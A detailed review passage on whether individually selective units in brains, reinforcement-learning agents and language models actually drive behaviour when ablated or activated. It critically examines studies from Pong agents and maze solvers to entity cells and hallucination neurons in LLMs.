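The capture-the-flag agent developed in nearly the opposite order. Its highly selective unit appeared only after the network already represented the same knowledge in distributed form. The measures differ, since one is an average over thousands of units and the other is for the best unit for one feature. Still, the contrast is a reason not to assume that selective units in agents are left over from early training.

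### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Even a clear effect of ablation can mislead researchers about what a part does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers fully understand, the processor from an early Atari games console. They simulated its 3,510 transistors running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, disabled the transistors one at a time, and checked whether each game still started.

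Jonas and Kording disabled single transistors in a chip that ran three video games. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. Some transistors were necessary for one game alone, so a naive reader of the results would identify a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple operations such as addition, and one can be critical for a particular game without being specialised for it.

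An experimenter could make the same mistake with a footballer. If removing a unit stops all shooting, the unit may represent shooting, but it may also help the player balance on one leg or reach the ball. Testing other behaviours, such as running and getting up, helps to tell these apart, because removing a balance unit should impair them and removing a shooting unit should not. This test is limited when there are few behaviours to compare. With only three games run on the microprocessor, a part that only one game uses looks like a part made for that game. Jonas and Kording think simpler tests, such as making the chip repeat one arithmetic operation, would have revealed more.

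The analogy is imperfect because engineers designed the chip from general-purpose parts, while training may well produce specialised ones. Jonas and Kording themselves note that in simple animals, such as worms and flies, destroying a single neuron can markedly change behaviour.

### Silencing a selective brain area

Neuroscientists have also found the opposite, a selective area whose loss hardly mattered. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, trained two monkeys to judge which way a pattern was moving and to answer by looking at one of two targets. They recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion, and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where neurons gradually increase or decrease their firing as evidence for a choice builds up.

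A score measured how well a neuron's activity predicted the monkey's choice when the stimulus was the same, with 0.5 meaning no relationship. The average was 0.70 for LIP neurons and 0.54 for MT neurons. Selectivity alone would suggest that the decision happened in LIP.

The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, and confirmed with electrodes that the neurons had stopped firing. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant over 21 sessions. This was not simply because the LIP injections failed, since they did affect behaviour in a separate task. When the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the affected side about 9% less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate.

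MT resembles unit *a* in the kicking network, which predicts the behaviour poorly even though the behaviour depends on it. LIP could resemble *k*, which follows the decision without influencing it, or *c*, which influences the decision but has a substitute. Katz and colleagues looked for substitution by other areas. They found no sign of recovery during or across sessions, and placing both targets on the side served by the silenced LIP made no clear difference, but they could not rule substitution out.

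Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) found evidence of a substitute for the silenced neurons in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*. They mapped the relevant part of LIP in four monkeys and silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues (2016) had. All four monkeys became biased against the target on the affected side, but the bias shrank and had nearly disappeared by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias also weakened from one session to the next.

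Other parts of the brain had apparently taken over, and Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that "causation does not imply necessity". They suspect that the earlier study silenced too few of the relevant neurons, which would have made any effect weaker and the recovery faster. However, silencing LIP mostly shifted the monkeys' preference between the two sides and had an inconsistent effect on their sensitivity to the evidence, so the result doesn't show that the decision is made in LIP.

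A trained network with fixed weights cannot relearn a task after an ablation. Any compensation has to come from existing units, like *r*, or from changes in a recurrent agent's hidden state during a game. This makes ablation easier to interpret in an artificial network than in a brain. But if training continues after the ablation, the network can learn to do without the unit, as the monkeys apparently learned to do without LIP.

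## What happened when researchers changed units inside trained agents?

The football and capture-the-flag studies did not change any units, but researchers have changed units in other networks that choose actions, including a Pong player, maze agents, simulated cars and robots, and a Sudoku solver. A unit's selectivity predicted its effect on behaviour well in some of these networks and poorly in others.

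### An important unit that barely separates the actions

The Pong agent that Norton describes has 64 units in its first trained layer, but only three are active (with an average activity above 0.01), few enough to examine individually. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points. The intact agent's average score, meaning its points minus its opponent's, was +19.4.

Norton measured how well each unit separates the agent's three moves (up, down and stay) and how closely it follows the agent's value estimate, a second output that predicts future reward.

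| Unit | Fisher ratio for moves | Correlation with value estimate | Score after zeroing this unit alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | 0.724 | 0.513 | Not reported |
| 47 | 0.801 | 0.277 | Not reported |
| 54 | 0.014 | 0.516 | +7.4 |

Zeroing unit 54 lowered the agent's score by 12 points per game, even though a search for units that separate the moves would rank it last. Its Fisher ratio was 0.014, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 53% for two moves and bell-shaped activity.

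Norton's explanation, that unit 54 carries the value estimate, is incomplete. The training algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), uses the value estimate to adjust the weights, but during play the agent picks its moves from the policy output alone. Once the weights are fixed, removing unit 54 can therefore lower the score only by changing the policy's choices. Unit 42 also follows the value estimate just as closely. Norton adds that a small network can predict the value estimate almost perfectly from the three units together (R² = 0.993), but this result was almost guaranteed because the agent computes the estimate from this layer, where the other 61 units are nearly inactive.

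Unit 54 more likely matters in combination with the other two. In the kicking network described earlier, unit *a* predicted kicks poorly, yet the agent never kicked without it. Unit 54 could similarly determine how strongly units 42 and 47 have to respond before the paddle moves. Setting unit 54 to zero may also have disrupted the network in itself, if zero is an unusual value for that unit. Fixing the unit at its mean instead would help distinguish these explanations. There are no scores for removing unit 42 or 47 alone, so unit 54 could still be the least important of the three.

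Norton also removed all the active units at once, and every Pong agent's score dropped to −21, the worst possible. This was inevitable, because the next layer then gets the same input whatever is on the screen, so the agent cannot react to the ball. The reverse test is more informative. In another Pong agent, which had three active units, zeroing all the other units in the layer lowered the score only from +15.2 to +14.8.

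Removing the active units also gave a score of −21 in agents that had trained for only 5 million steps. At that stage the intact agents were still playing at about the level of random moves, so removing units could hardly lower their score. The result is therefore weak evidence for Norton's conclusion that these units were necessary from the start.

In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, removing units can break a behaviour that needs no information. Always pressing "up" earns about 65% of the best possible score, and one agent with five active units did no better, scoring 20.8. Its score fell to 0 when Norton zeroed those five units, but was 22.4 when Norton instead zeroed the active units in the next layer. The likely reason is that the output layer's biases favour "up" when it receives no input, whereas the biases of the layer before it push the agent towards some other constant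 move. The first removal therefore probably replaced one constant move with a worse one.

### Units that follow location without controlling it

The reverse of unit 54 would be a unit that follows a relevant quantity closely but has little effect. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, looked for such mismatches in agents that earn a reward by stopping between positions 95 and 105 on a track that runs from 0 to 200. On half of the trials, a signal marks the reward zone. On the other half, the agent has to work out its position by adding up its speed, which varies randomly from step to step. The agent in their main example has a recurrent network of 512 units.

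The researchers ranked these units in several ways. One ranking used the correlation between a unit's activity and the agent's position. Another used the unit's weight in the main principal components, which are the directions along which the network's activity varies most. For a third, the displacement score, they took one unit at a time, cut its influence on the other recurrent units, ran the agent at constant speed, and measured how far the agent's most likely stopping place moved. They then silenced increasing numbers of units in the order of each ranking, with randomly chosen units as the control.

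When Hawes and Nolan chose units by displacement score, changing about ten of them (fewer than 2%) shifted the stopping place predictably. They needed larger groups when they chose units by their weight in the principal components. Units with similar activity along the track could have very different effects. Hawes and Nolan tested this by taking the 16 units that correlated best with position, splitting them into those with high and low displacement scores, and silencing each half separately.

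The displacement ranking had an advantage because it already measured something close to the outcome. However, its scores came from single units at constant speed, while the later tests silenced groups of units on ordinary trials with varying speed, so the test was not entirely circular. The ranking also requires a separate experiment for each of the 512 units. A recording of normal behaviour gives the correlation with position for all of them at once, so researchers would much prefer to rely on that correlation.

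The agent clearly uses location, despite the poor match between tuning and effect. When Hawes and Nolan held the first two principal components at values typical of a place far from the reward zone, the agent didn't stop anywhere on the track. When they held them at values typical of the zone or just before it, the agent stopped all along the track. But a unit's correlation with location is a poor measure of how much it contributes to the network's location signal.

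Part of the reason is that a unit's effect depends on where its output goes, which a recording of its activity does not show. Hawes and Nolan found that the strongest patterns in the recurrent weights link units with similar displacement scores. Small components of the activity can also matter. The sixth principal component accounts for only 4.1% of the variation, yet holding it at zero reduced performance on trials without the signal by 93%.

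### Redirecting a maze agent with one unit

In a maze agent, changing a single selective unit was often enough to change where the agent went. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that other researchers had trained to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner of the maze. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

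The network has 15 convolutional layers and no memory. About halfway through, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze. Counting each number as a unit gives 32,768 units. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and found 11 channels whose activity followed it. In channel 55, for example, activity was positive at the cheese's location and mostly negative elsewhere.

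They then set one unit in channel 55 to +5.5, a value they had chosen by trying several on one maze, and left the rest of the network alone. The agent often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. The method worked best for targets near the agent's usual route to the top right. The agent sometimes ignored the artificial target, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

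To measure the effect, the researchers removed the cheese from the maze and calculated the agent's probability of making each move on the direct path to a target. They took the geometric mean of these probabilities and averaged it over all the squares of small mazes. The result was 0.647 when they changed one unit in channel 55, and 0.695 when they changed one unit in each of the 11 channels. Because these are averages per move, the difference compounds along the path. Over ten moves, 0.647 per move gives a 1.3% chance of walking straight to the target, while 0.695 gives 2.6%. These percentages understate how often the agent reaches the target, because it can also take a less direct route.

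Placing real cheese at the target worked even better. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network also tracks the cheese through units outside the 11 channels. An experiment in the team's blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, supports this. Zeroing all of channel 55 "reliably but subtly" weakened the agent's pursuit of the cheese. Changing the channel is therefore often sufficient to redirect the agent, but the channel is far from necessary for pursuing the cheese, like unit *c* in the earlier example, which had a duplicate.

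Setting a unit to a high value could redirect the agent for reasons unrelated to cheese, so Mini and colleagues also ran a test that used only natural activity. They replaced the activity of all 11 channels with activity recorded in a different maze, and checked whether the agent's most likely move changed at the square where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly by carrying information about the cheese's location, although the 11% suggests that they carry some other information too.

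The maps for channels 42, 55 and 88 follow the cheese equally convincingly, but changing units in these channels did not have equal effects. The blog post reports that changing a unit in channel 88 had much the same effect as changing one in channel 55, while changing one in channel 42 affected the agent only in certain parts of the maze. The channels' selectivity therefore showed what they represented, but not how much each one influenced the agent.

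An agent with several goals seems to have developed a different code. In the game Heist, the player collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order, and then a gem. In an agent trained on this game, the same channels respond to all four objects at different levels, and no channel specialises in one of them. Without any change to its units, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time in a cross-shaped maze without locks. Adding 4.8 to every unit in one of its later convolutional layers made it take the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time.

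The shift may work because activity in this layer rises as the agent collects keys, so a general increase resembles a later stage of the game. That would explain the switch from blue to green, but not why a decrease favours the red key, which comes last. A search for selective units could easily miss a code like this, because if the green key corresponds to a middle level of activity, no single threshold separates it from the other objects.

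### Driving units in simulated cars and robots

Without a map like the one the maze researchers had, it is less obvious which unit to change to make a robot turn or crouch. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022), Li, Peng and colleagues recorded the activity of a trained agent's units over five episodes, along with measures of its movement such as speed and turning rate. They cut each recording into overlapping windows of 64 time steps and calculated the strength of each frequency in each window. For each measure of movement, they picked the unit whose frequencies matched it best.

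They then made the agent move by fixing the chosen unit at a constant value *v*:

*v* = *c* × (1 − 2|*p*|/π)

Here *p* is the average phase difference between the unit and the movement at their main frequency. If the two rise and fall together, *p* is 0 and the bracket is 1. If one rises while the other falls, *p* is π and the bracket is −1, so the unit must be negative to increase the movement. The experimenter usually set the strength *c* by trying different values and watching the agent.

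In the driving test, agents learned on 50 simulated roads with light traffic and then drove on 20 new ones with heavier traffic and obstacles. A human could help by pressing keys that activated the chosen units, or by taking over the steering and throttle. The table gives the results for agents trained with PPO, whose networks had two hidden layers of 256 units. Each collision adds 1 to the cost.

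| Driver | Success rate | Cost per episode | Steps with human input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent alone | 0.75 | 3.37 | 0 |
| Agent, with human taking the controls | 0.92 | 0.32 | 30.6 |
| Agent, with human driving its units | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| Human alone | 0.95 | 0.47 | 405.6 |

The improvement over the agent alone is partly due to the human, who can see trouble coming. The comparison with taking the controls is more useful, because a human helps in both cases. Changing the units worked at least as well as taking the controls. The small number of steps with human input understates the human's influence, because it counts only key presses, and one press can hold a unit at its new value for many steps.

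Li and colleagues ran a similar test with a four-legged robot that had no sensors for its surroundings. On ground full of obstacles, it covered a distance of 6.6 by itself and 16.9 when a human steered it by changing its units. A robot with vision, trained specifically to avoid obstacles, covered 18.6. They also got a two-legged robot to crouch, jump and do a backflip, although its training had rewarded only moving forwards. The backflip required changing several units at once, matched to height, pitch and the force at the knees.

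These experiments show that changing the chosen units is enough to change an agent's movement in a controllable way. They are weaker evidence that matching by frequency found the right units, because the main results include no comparison with randomly chosen units, and an experimenter who can tune the strength by eye may be able to produce a turn with many different units. In another test, an automatic controller steered a different four-legged robot through its turning unit about as precisely as a robot that receives explicit heading commands. This test has the same weakness, because the controller kept correcting the unit's value until the heading was right, so any unit with a steady effect on turning might have worked.

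A good match can also suggest the opposite of a unit's real effect. The driving agent gets its own speed as an input, so a unit that matches speed may only reflect that input. Forcing such a unit to a high value could make the agent brake, as though it were going too fast. The formula would predict acceleration, because the unit and the speed normally rise together. Trying out different strengths would reveal this mistake, which can't be seen from the recording alone.

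### Sudoku units that decide which cell to fill

Selectivity predicted a unit's effect most precisely in a network that solves Sudoku. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. Each output puts one digit in one cell. The network completely solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

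These units respond to a "naked single", an empty cell in which only one digit is still possible. For every cell and every unit in the last hidden layer, Kniazev and Fijalkow calculated the unit's mean activity when the cell had exactly one possible digit, then subtracted its highest mean activity for any other number of possible digits. Nearly all the differences were close to zero, but a small separate group was above 3.0. These came from 91 units, one for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other ten.

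Chance could produce a few striking matches among roughly 280,000 pairs of cells and units, but it would not have produced one or two dedicated units for every cell on the board.

Before the last hidden layer, the correct digit already has the highest score of the nine in 98.8% of cases. When a cell's unit becomes active, it raises the scores of all nine digits for that cell by nearly the same amount and barely changes the scores for other cells. The correct digit stays ahead of the other eight, so the unit does not determine the digit, but that move now scores higher than moves elsewhere on the board.

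To test this, Kniazev and Fijalkow collected 1,000 boards with two naked singles each. The network was about to fill one of the two cells. They fixed that cell's unit or units at their mean and compared the effect on both cells.

| Move | Change in score | Change in probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct digit in the targeted cell | −11.4 | −0.59 |
| Correct digit in the other cell | +0.7 | Not reported |

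The scores are logits, the raw numbers that the network converts into probabilities. A fall of 11.4 divides a move's odds relative to an unchanged alternative by about 90,000. The targeted move must therefore have started with a probability of around 0.59 and lost almost all of it. The other cell is a good control because it is on the same board and in the same condition. If the ablation had just disrupted the last layer, both moves' scores should have fallen.

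The unit is necessary for filling that cell at that moment, but may not be necessary for solving the puzzle. After the ablation, the network can fill the other cell, which is also a correct move. By the time it returns to the first cell, other moves may have run out, and it could choose the correct digit without the unit. Kniazev and Fijalkow did not test whether a network without these units solves fewer puzzles.

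Selectivity was probably such a good guide in this network for two reasons. First, the units are in the last hidden layer, so their outputs feed almost directly into the scores for moves, and one can calculate most of their effect from the weights. Unit 54 in the Pong agent, by contrast, acts through a further hidden layer, where its effect can depend on other units. Second, the solutions used in training always fill every naked single before trying anything else. The fact that a cell has only one possible digit is therefore very nearly enough to select the move that fills it, which makes it a natural thing for a unit near the output to detect.

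### Networks in which single units have little effect

Not every network has units like these. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) trained agents on three simple control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and swinging a pole up on the cart and then balancing it. Each agent had hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. In the agent trained on the third task, the activity of single units was only weakly correlated with the agent's actions. Meyes and colleagues concluded that units contribute in larger groups rather than individually.

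Their ablations zeroed blocks of neighbouring units, from 5% to 90% of a layer, but never one unit alone, so they do not test this directly. The order of units in such a layer is arbitrary, so each block is in effect a random group. On the combined task, zeroing units 100 to 119 or 270 to 289 in the first layer made the agent fail, while most other blocks of 20 had little effect. On the balancing task, the agent generally did as well as before with up to half of its first layer zeroed.

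The blocks of 20 units overlapped, each starting ten units after the previous one, so nearly every unit belonged to two blocks. If a single unit in the block from 100 to 119 had been essential, one of the two neighbouring blocks should also have caused a failure. If neither did, that would suggest the agent can do without either half of the block but not both, as with the duplicate units *c* and *d*. Checking this would require the scores for both neighbouring blocks.

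When Meyes and colleagues removed units 100 to 119, one of the blocks whose removal caused failure, the activity of the remaining units became more strongly correlated with the agent's actions. They suggest that strong correlations indicate a fragile representation. But a failed agent also sees different things and moves differently. A cart stuck in one repetitive motion could produce high correlations in many units without any change in what those units represent. The pendulum task also showed the opposite pattern, with higher scores when the correlations were stronger and more varied.

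One experiment did change units one at a time, in a much larger agent called VPT (Video PreTraining), which has 250 million parameters and plays the building game Minecraft. VPT learned first from 70,000 hours of video of people playing, and then by reinforcement learning. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) examines 300 frames in which the agent attacks a villager standing under some leaves, apparently mistaking him for a tree, and then looks up to chop the wood above. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues zeroed each of the 8,192 outputs of the agent's attention layers, which combine information from different moments, and recorded how the probability of attacking changed. Doing this for every frame took about 2.5 million ablations.

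Ablating a single unit had a noticeable effect only when the agent was undecided. When the probability of attacking was close to 0% or 100%, none of the 8,192 ablations made a noticeable difference. This could mean that many units support a confident decision, so losing one changes little.

The units' smaller influence when the agent is confident could also be a result of measuring probabilities. Lowering the logit for attacking by 1 takes a probability of 50% down to 27%, but one of 99.99% only to 99.97%. Jucys and colleagues considered this and found nearly the same pattern with the logarithm of the probability. This is a good check for probabilities close to 0%, where the logarithm changes about as much as the logit, but not for those close to 100%, where the logarithm hardly changes. Comparing the logits, as Kniazev and Fijalkow did for Sudoku, would show whether the units really have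 less influence when the agent is confident.

The ablations also lasted only one frame and used a fixed recording, so their effects could not build up as they would in play. Even a small change in the probability of turning left can matter if it persists for several seconds and takes the agent somewhere else. The most sensitive test of a footballer's shooting unit would therefore start when the player is about equally likely to shoot or pass, and keep the unit switched off until the player has kicked the ball.

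## Do single units control what language models do?

In the Sudoku network, single units near the output largely determined which cell the network filled next. Language models are the same type of network, but they are far larger and handle much more than 81 cells. Researchers have reported units in them linked to particular people and places, languages, false answers, the chance of success and personality traits. The evidence that changing one unit changes the output in a specific, predictable way is good only for people and places, and most of it comes from one model.

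### Where the units are

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer adds to. The attention part of a layer moves information between tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part works on each token separately and contains most of the units that researchers study. An MLP unit computes its activity from a weighted sum of the residual stream, so it responds to a particular pattern there. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, by this activity and adds the result to the residual stream. With an activity of −3, for example, it subtracts three times its output vector.

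The best-known early example comes from an LSTM, an older type of network. In 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained one to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews, and found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity separated positive reviews from negative ones. When they fixed it at a high or low value, the network wrote praise or complaints. In 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest found that removing the unit barely affected how well a classifier could read sentiment from the hidden state, and that a classifier using 100 random units did better than one using the sentiment unit alone. These results are compatible because one unit could set the tone of the text even though many others also carried information about sentiment.

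### Units for people and places

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for "entity cells", MLP units that each stand for one person, place or thing. They took 200 popular entities from PopQA, a collection of factual questions. The entities were 48 people, 82 places, 6 organisations and 64 others, mostly films and television series. They searched seven models, and their main results come from Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers and about 530,000 MLP units.

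For each entity, they gave the model phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and recorded every unit at the last token of the name. To put the units on a common scale, they subtracted each unit's mean activity over 399 generic prompts and divided by its standard deviation. Calling the result *z*, they scored each unit by

stability = (mean of *z*)² / standard deviation of *z*

where both are taken over the prompts about that entity. The highest-scoring unit became the entity's candidate.

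The score is high for units that are strongly active whatever the phrase asks about, but it is unreliable here because each entity had only two prompts. A unit with *z* values of 10 and 12 has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 121. A much less active unit with values of 3.00 and 3.02 scores about 906, because its two values happen to be nearly equal. Among half a million units, some will have nearly equal values by chance.

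But 99% of the candidates were in the first six of the 28 layers, whereas coincidences alone would be scattered over all of them. Yona and colleagues take this as a sign that the model identifies entities early. The score may also favour early layers, because activity at the name in those layers has had little chance to be influenced by words such as "origin" in the rest of the phrase. This can't be the whole explanation, since the same score picked candidates from later and more scattered layers in other model families.

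The search also never checks whether a unit responds to other entities. The published list gives one unit for both Troy and Helen of Troy, and one for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers recorded activity at that word, so these units may respond to the word rather than the entity. Other units passed stricter tests, in which the search found one unit for most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama", one for "FBI" and its full form, and one for "Paris" in several scripts. However, these tests covered only one entity for each kind of variation.

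### Suppressing and activating an entity's unit

Yona and colleagues tested whether the model uses these units by multiplying a unit's activity by factors down to −3 and measuring how well the model still recalled facts about the entity. On their scale, 1 is normal recall and 0 is the model's recall for an unfamiliar name. When they multiplied the Obama unit's activity by −3, recall about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 units, 131 passed automated checks that the intervention caused a substantial loss specific to the unit's entity and did not break the model generally.

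Yona and colleagues call this evidence of necessity, but multiplying by −3 is a much stronger intervention than ablation. It reverses the sign of the unit's output and triples its size. In the earlier network with the duplicate units *c* and *d*, fixing *c* at 0 did not stop the kicks, but multiplying it by −3 would, because the sum 2*c* + 2*d* − 1 drops to −5. The 131 units therefore strongly and specifically influence recall, but recall might still work without many of them.

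The activation test is more convincing. The researchers replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They set the model's internal activity at X to the average for all entities, so that X resembled a generic famous name, and then set one unit to a value typical of the missing entity. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. Given the real names, the model answered 109 of 262 questions correctly, and they ran the test on those 109.

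| Activity at the placeholder | Correct answers out of 109 |
| --- | --- |
| Average entity only | 1.8% |
| Average entity plus another entity's unit | 1.8% |
| Average entity plus the right unit | 63.3% |

Activating the right unit recovered 69 answers, while activating a wrong one recovered two. Using several units per entity instead of one only raised the number of entities that passed from 41 to 42 of 79. The rest of the network can look up a spouse once it has the right entity, so the unit doesn't have to contain the answer.

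The 63.3% is probably too high, because the researchers tried nine intervention strengths for each entity and kept the best. That search can't account for the whole effect, since nine independent attempts, each with a 1.8% chance of success, would produce at least one success only about 15% of the time. A bigger concern is that the highest strengths push the unit's activity far outside its normal range. The strengths ranged from 1, which gives the unit its usual value for the entity, to 200, which moves it 200 times as far from the average.

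### The same test in other models

The result was much weaker in models other than Qwen2.5. To compare models, Yona and colleagues allowed up to five units per entity. An entity passed the activation test if activating its units restored at least 30% of the answer's normal probability and clearly beat both activating a wrong entity's units and not intervening.

| Model | Passed suppression test (of 200) | Also passed activation test | Share of all 200 |
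| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

In OLMo, 62% of the entities that passed the first test also passed the second, compared with 57% in Qwen2.5, so OLMo looks better than its total suggests. But suppressing an OLMo unit also reduced recall about the control entity, so the effects were less specific. Results were mixed in Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family as Qwen2.5.

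The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B was the only close match. It had the same top unit for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 units passed the suppression test. The units therefore persist through further training, but this is not an independent replication, because the tuned model started as a copy of the original. The weak results in the other models could mean that they spread each entity over more units, which a search for the single most stable unit would miss.

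### Language units depend on the measure of importance

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) checked whether several claims of this kind still hold when the method changes. They tested 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. One claim was that a model has separate units for Chinese and English, so that removing one set harms only one language.

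They used 44 sentences in each language, 32 to choose the units and 12 to test them. They ranked units by activity multiplied by gradient, where the gradient is how much a small change in the unit would change the model's prediction error. They then zeroed the top-ranked units, at most 1% of the total, and measured how much the error rose in each language. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random units. Removing "Chinese" units harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing "English" units harmed English significantly more in only five.

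In nine of the models, Wu and colleagues repeated the test with units ranked by how much more active they were for one language than for the other. The Chinese and English effects were now each significant in seven of the nine. A researcher using only the first measure would conclude that Chinese has its own units and English mostly doesn't, a difference that doesn't appear with the second measure.

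The measures can disagree because the first measures influence and the second measures selectivity, which didn't always match in the maze and track agents either. The tests used only 12 sentences per language, so the missing English effects are weak evidence that English units don't exist. Under the first measure, the sum of the two effects was significantly positive in every model, so the networks do have some language-specific structure. These results concern sets of units, and no single unit was responsible for a language.

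The audit also tested single units for concepts such as Paris. Forcing the most selective unit to a fixed value degraded the text without introducing the concept, whereas adding a direction made up of many units did introduce it. The units were also less selective on new data than on the data used to choose them. In one model, the average gap between a unit's activity with and without its concept fell from about 6 standard deviations to about 2. If the activity is bell-shaped, separation falls from almost perfect to a balanced accuracy of about 84%.

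The two tests differed, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the entity cells. In the placeholder test, the question already required a fact about some entity, and the unit only had to indicate which one. Making a model bring up Paris in a text about something else is harder. The two studies also chose their units differently, so they may not have tested the same kind of unit.

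### Units that predict false answers

A hallucination is a fluent but false answer. In 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that the activity of "H-neurons", fewer than 0.1% of a model's MLP units, predicted hallucinations. They also reported that scaling these units' activity changed how often hallucinations occurred. Two later studies examined how far these units generalise and whether other units also predict hallucinations.

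In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested two related 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma. They used 2,000 questions from each of three collections: general trivia, biomedicine and web searches. Each model answered each question ten times, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. A linear probe with an L1 penalty then selected between two and nine of the 348,160 MLP units.

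Prediction worked in Gemma 3, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.97 for biomedicine, 0.81 for trivia and 0.63 for web searches. But 19 of the 22 units selected across the three collections had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unit that the probe had not selected. When several units carry nearly the same signal, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, and small differences in the data determine which. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave sets that shared only 45% to 69% of their combined units. No unit appeared in the sets for all three collections.

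The evidence that these units affect answers is weaker than Cavus and colleagues suggest. They compared zeroing the selected units with zeroing the same number of random units from the same layers, using 500 questions and five random seeds.

| Model and questions | Accuracy, no change | Selected units zeroed | Random units zeroed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
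| MedGemma, biomedicine | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |

They report that both drops are statistically significant (p < 0.001 and p = 0.026) and conclude that the units have a causal effect beyond the random baseline. But the significance test compares the selected units with no change, not with the random units. In Gemma 3, the random units account for more than half of the drop, leaving a difference of one percentage point, or five questions in 500. In MedGemma, the random units raised accuracy by twice as much as the selected ones lowered it.

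If these units caused false answers, zeroing them should raise accuracy, but it lowered accuracy, and so did doubling their activity. One possible reason is that a probe can select both units that are active during correct answers and units that are active during false ones. Zeroing both kinds together would obscure the effect of each.

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) asked whether a probe trained on one kind of question works on another. They tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.783 when probes were tested on the domain they were trained on, and 0.563 when they were tested on a different one, which is not far above chance. They conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different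 hallucination units.

Cavus and colleagues found much better transfer in Gemma 3. A probe trained on trivia scored 0.87 on biomedicine and 0.72 on web searches, although one trained on biomedicine scored only 0.63 on trivia. The two studies probably disagree because they count different things as hallucinations. The questions Cavus and colleagues used were all factual, so a unit that responds to uncertain recall could help in all three domains. In the six-domain study, the finance task was to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, and the code task was to spot security flaws. Wrong answers on those tasks are errors of judgement, and there is little reason to expect them to involve the same units as a misremembered date.

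### Units that predict success

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) studied the opposite signal, whether the model is about to get the answer right. They trained a small network to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct, then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. The network predicted about as well with less than 1% of its inputs. They call the remaining inputs "value neurons". Each is one entry of the residual stream rather than an MLP unit, so every earlier layer can write to it and every later layer can read it.

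Predictions made before the model starts its answer are modestly accurate. Across four models and two sets of questions, the average area under the ROC curve was 0.67, compared with 0.62 when using only the length of the question. The selected entries are fairly stable, though. The top 1% of entries in Qwen-2.5-7B and the top 1% in a version trained further on mathematics had 28% of their combined entries in common, compared with 0.5% expected by chance.

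The mathematics model normally solved 75.2% of MATH500, a set of 500 problems. It did far worse when Xu and colleagues zeroed 1% of the entries, about 36 of 3,584, in one layer at a time.

| Entries zeroed | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value entries | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% |
| Random entries | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Entries that best predict the next token | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% |
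| Entries chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% |

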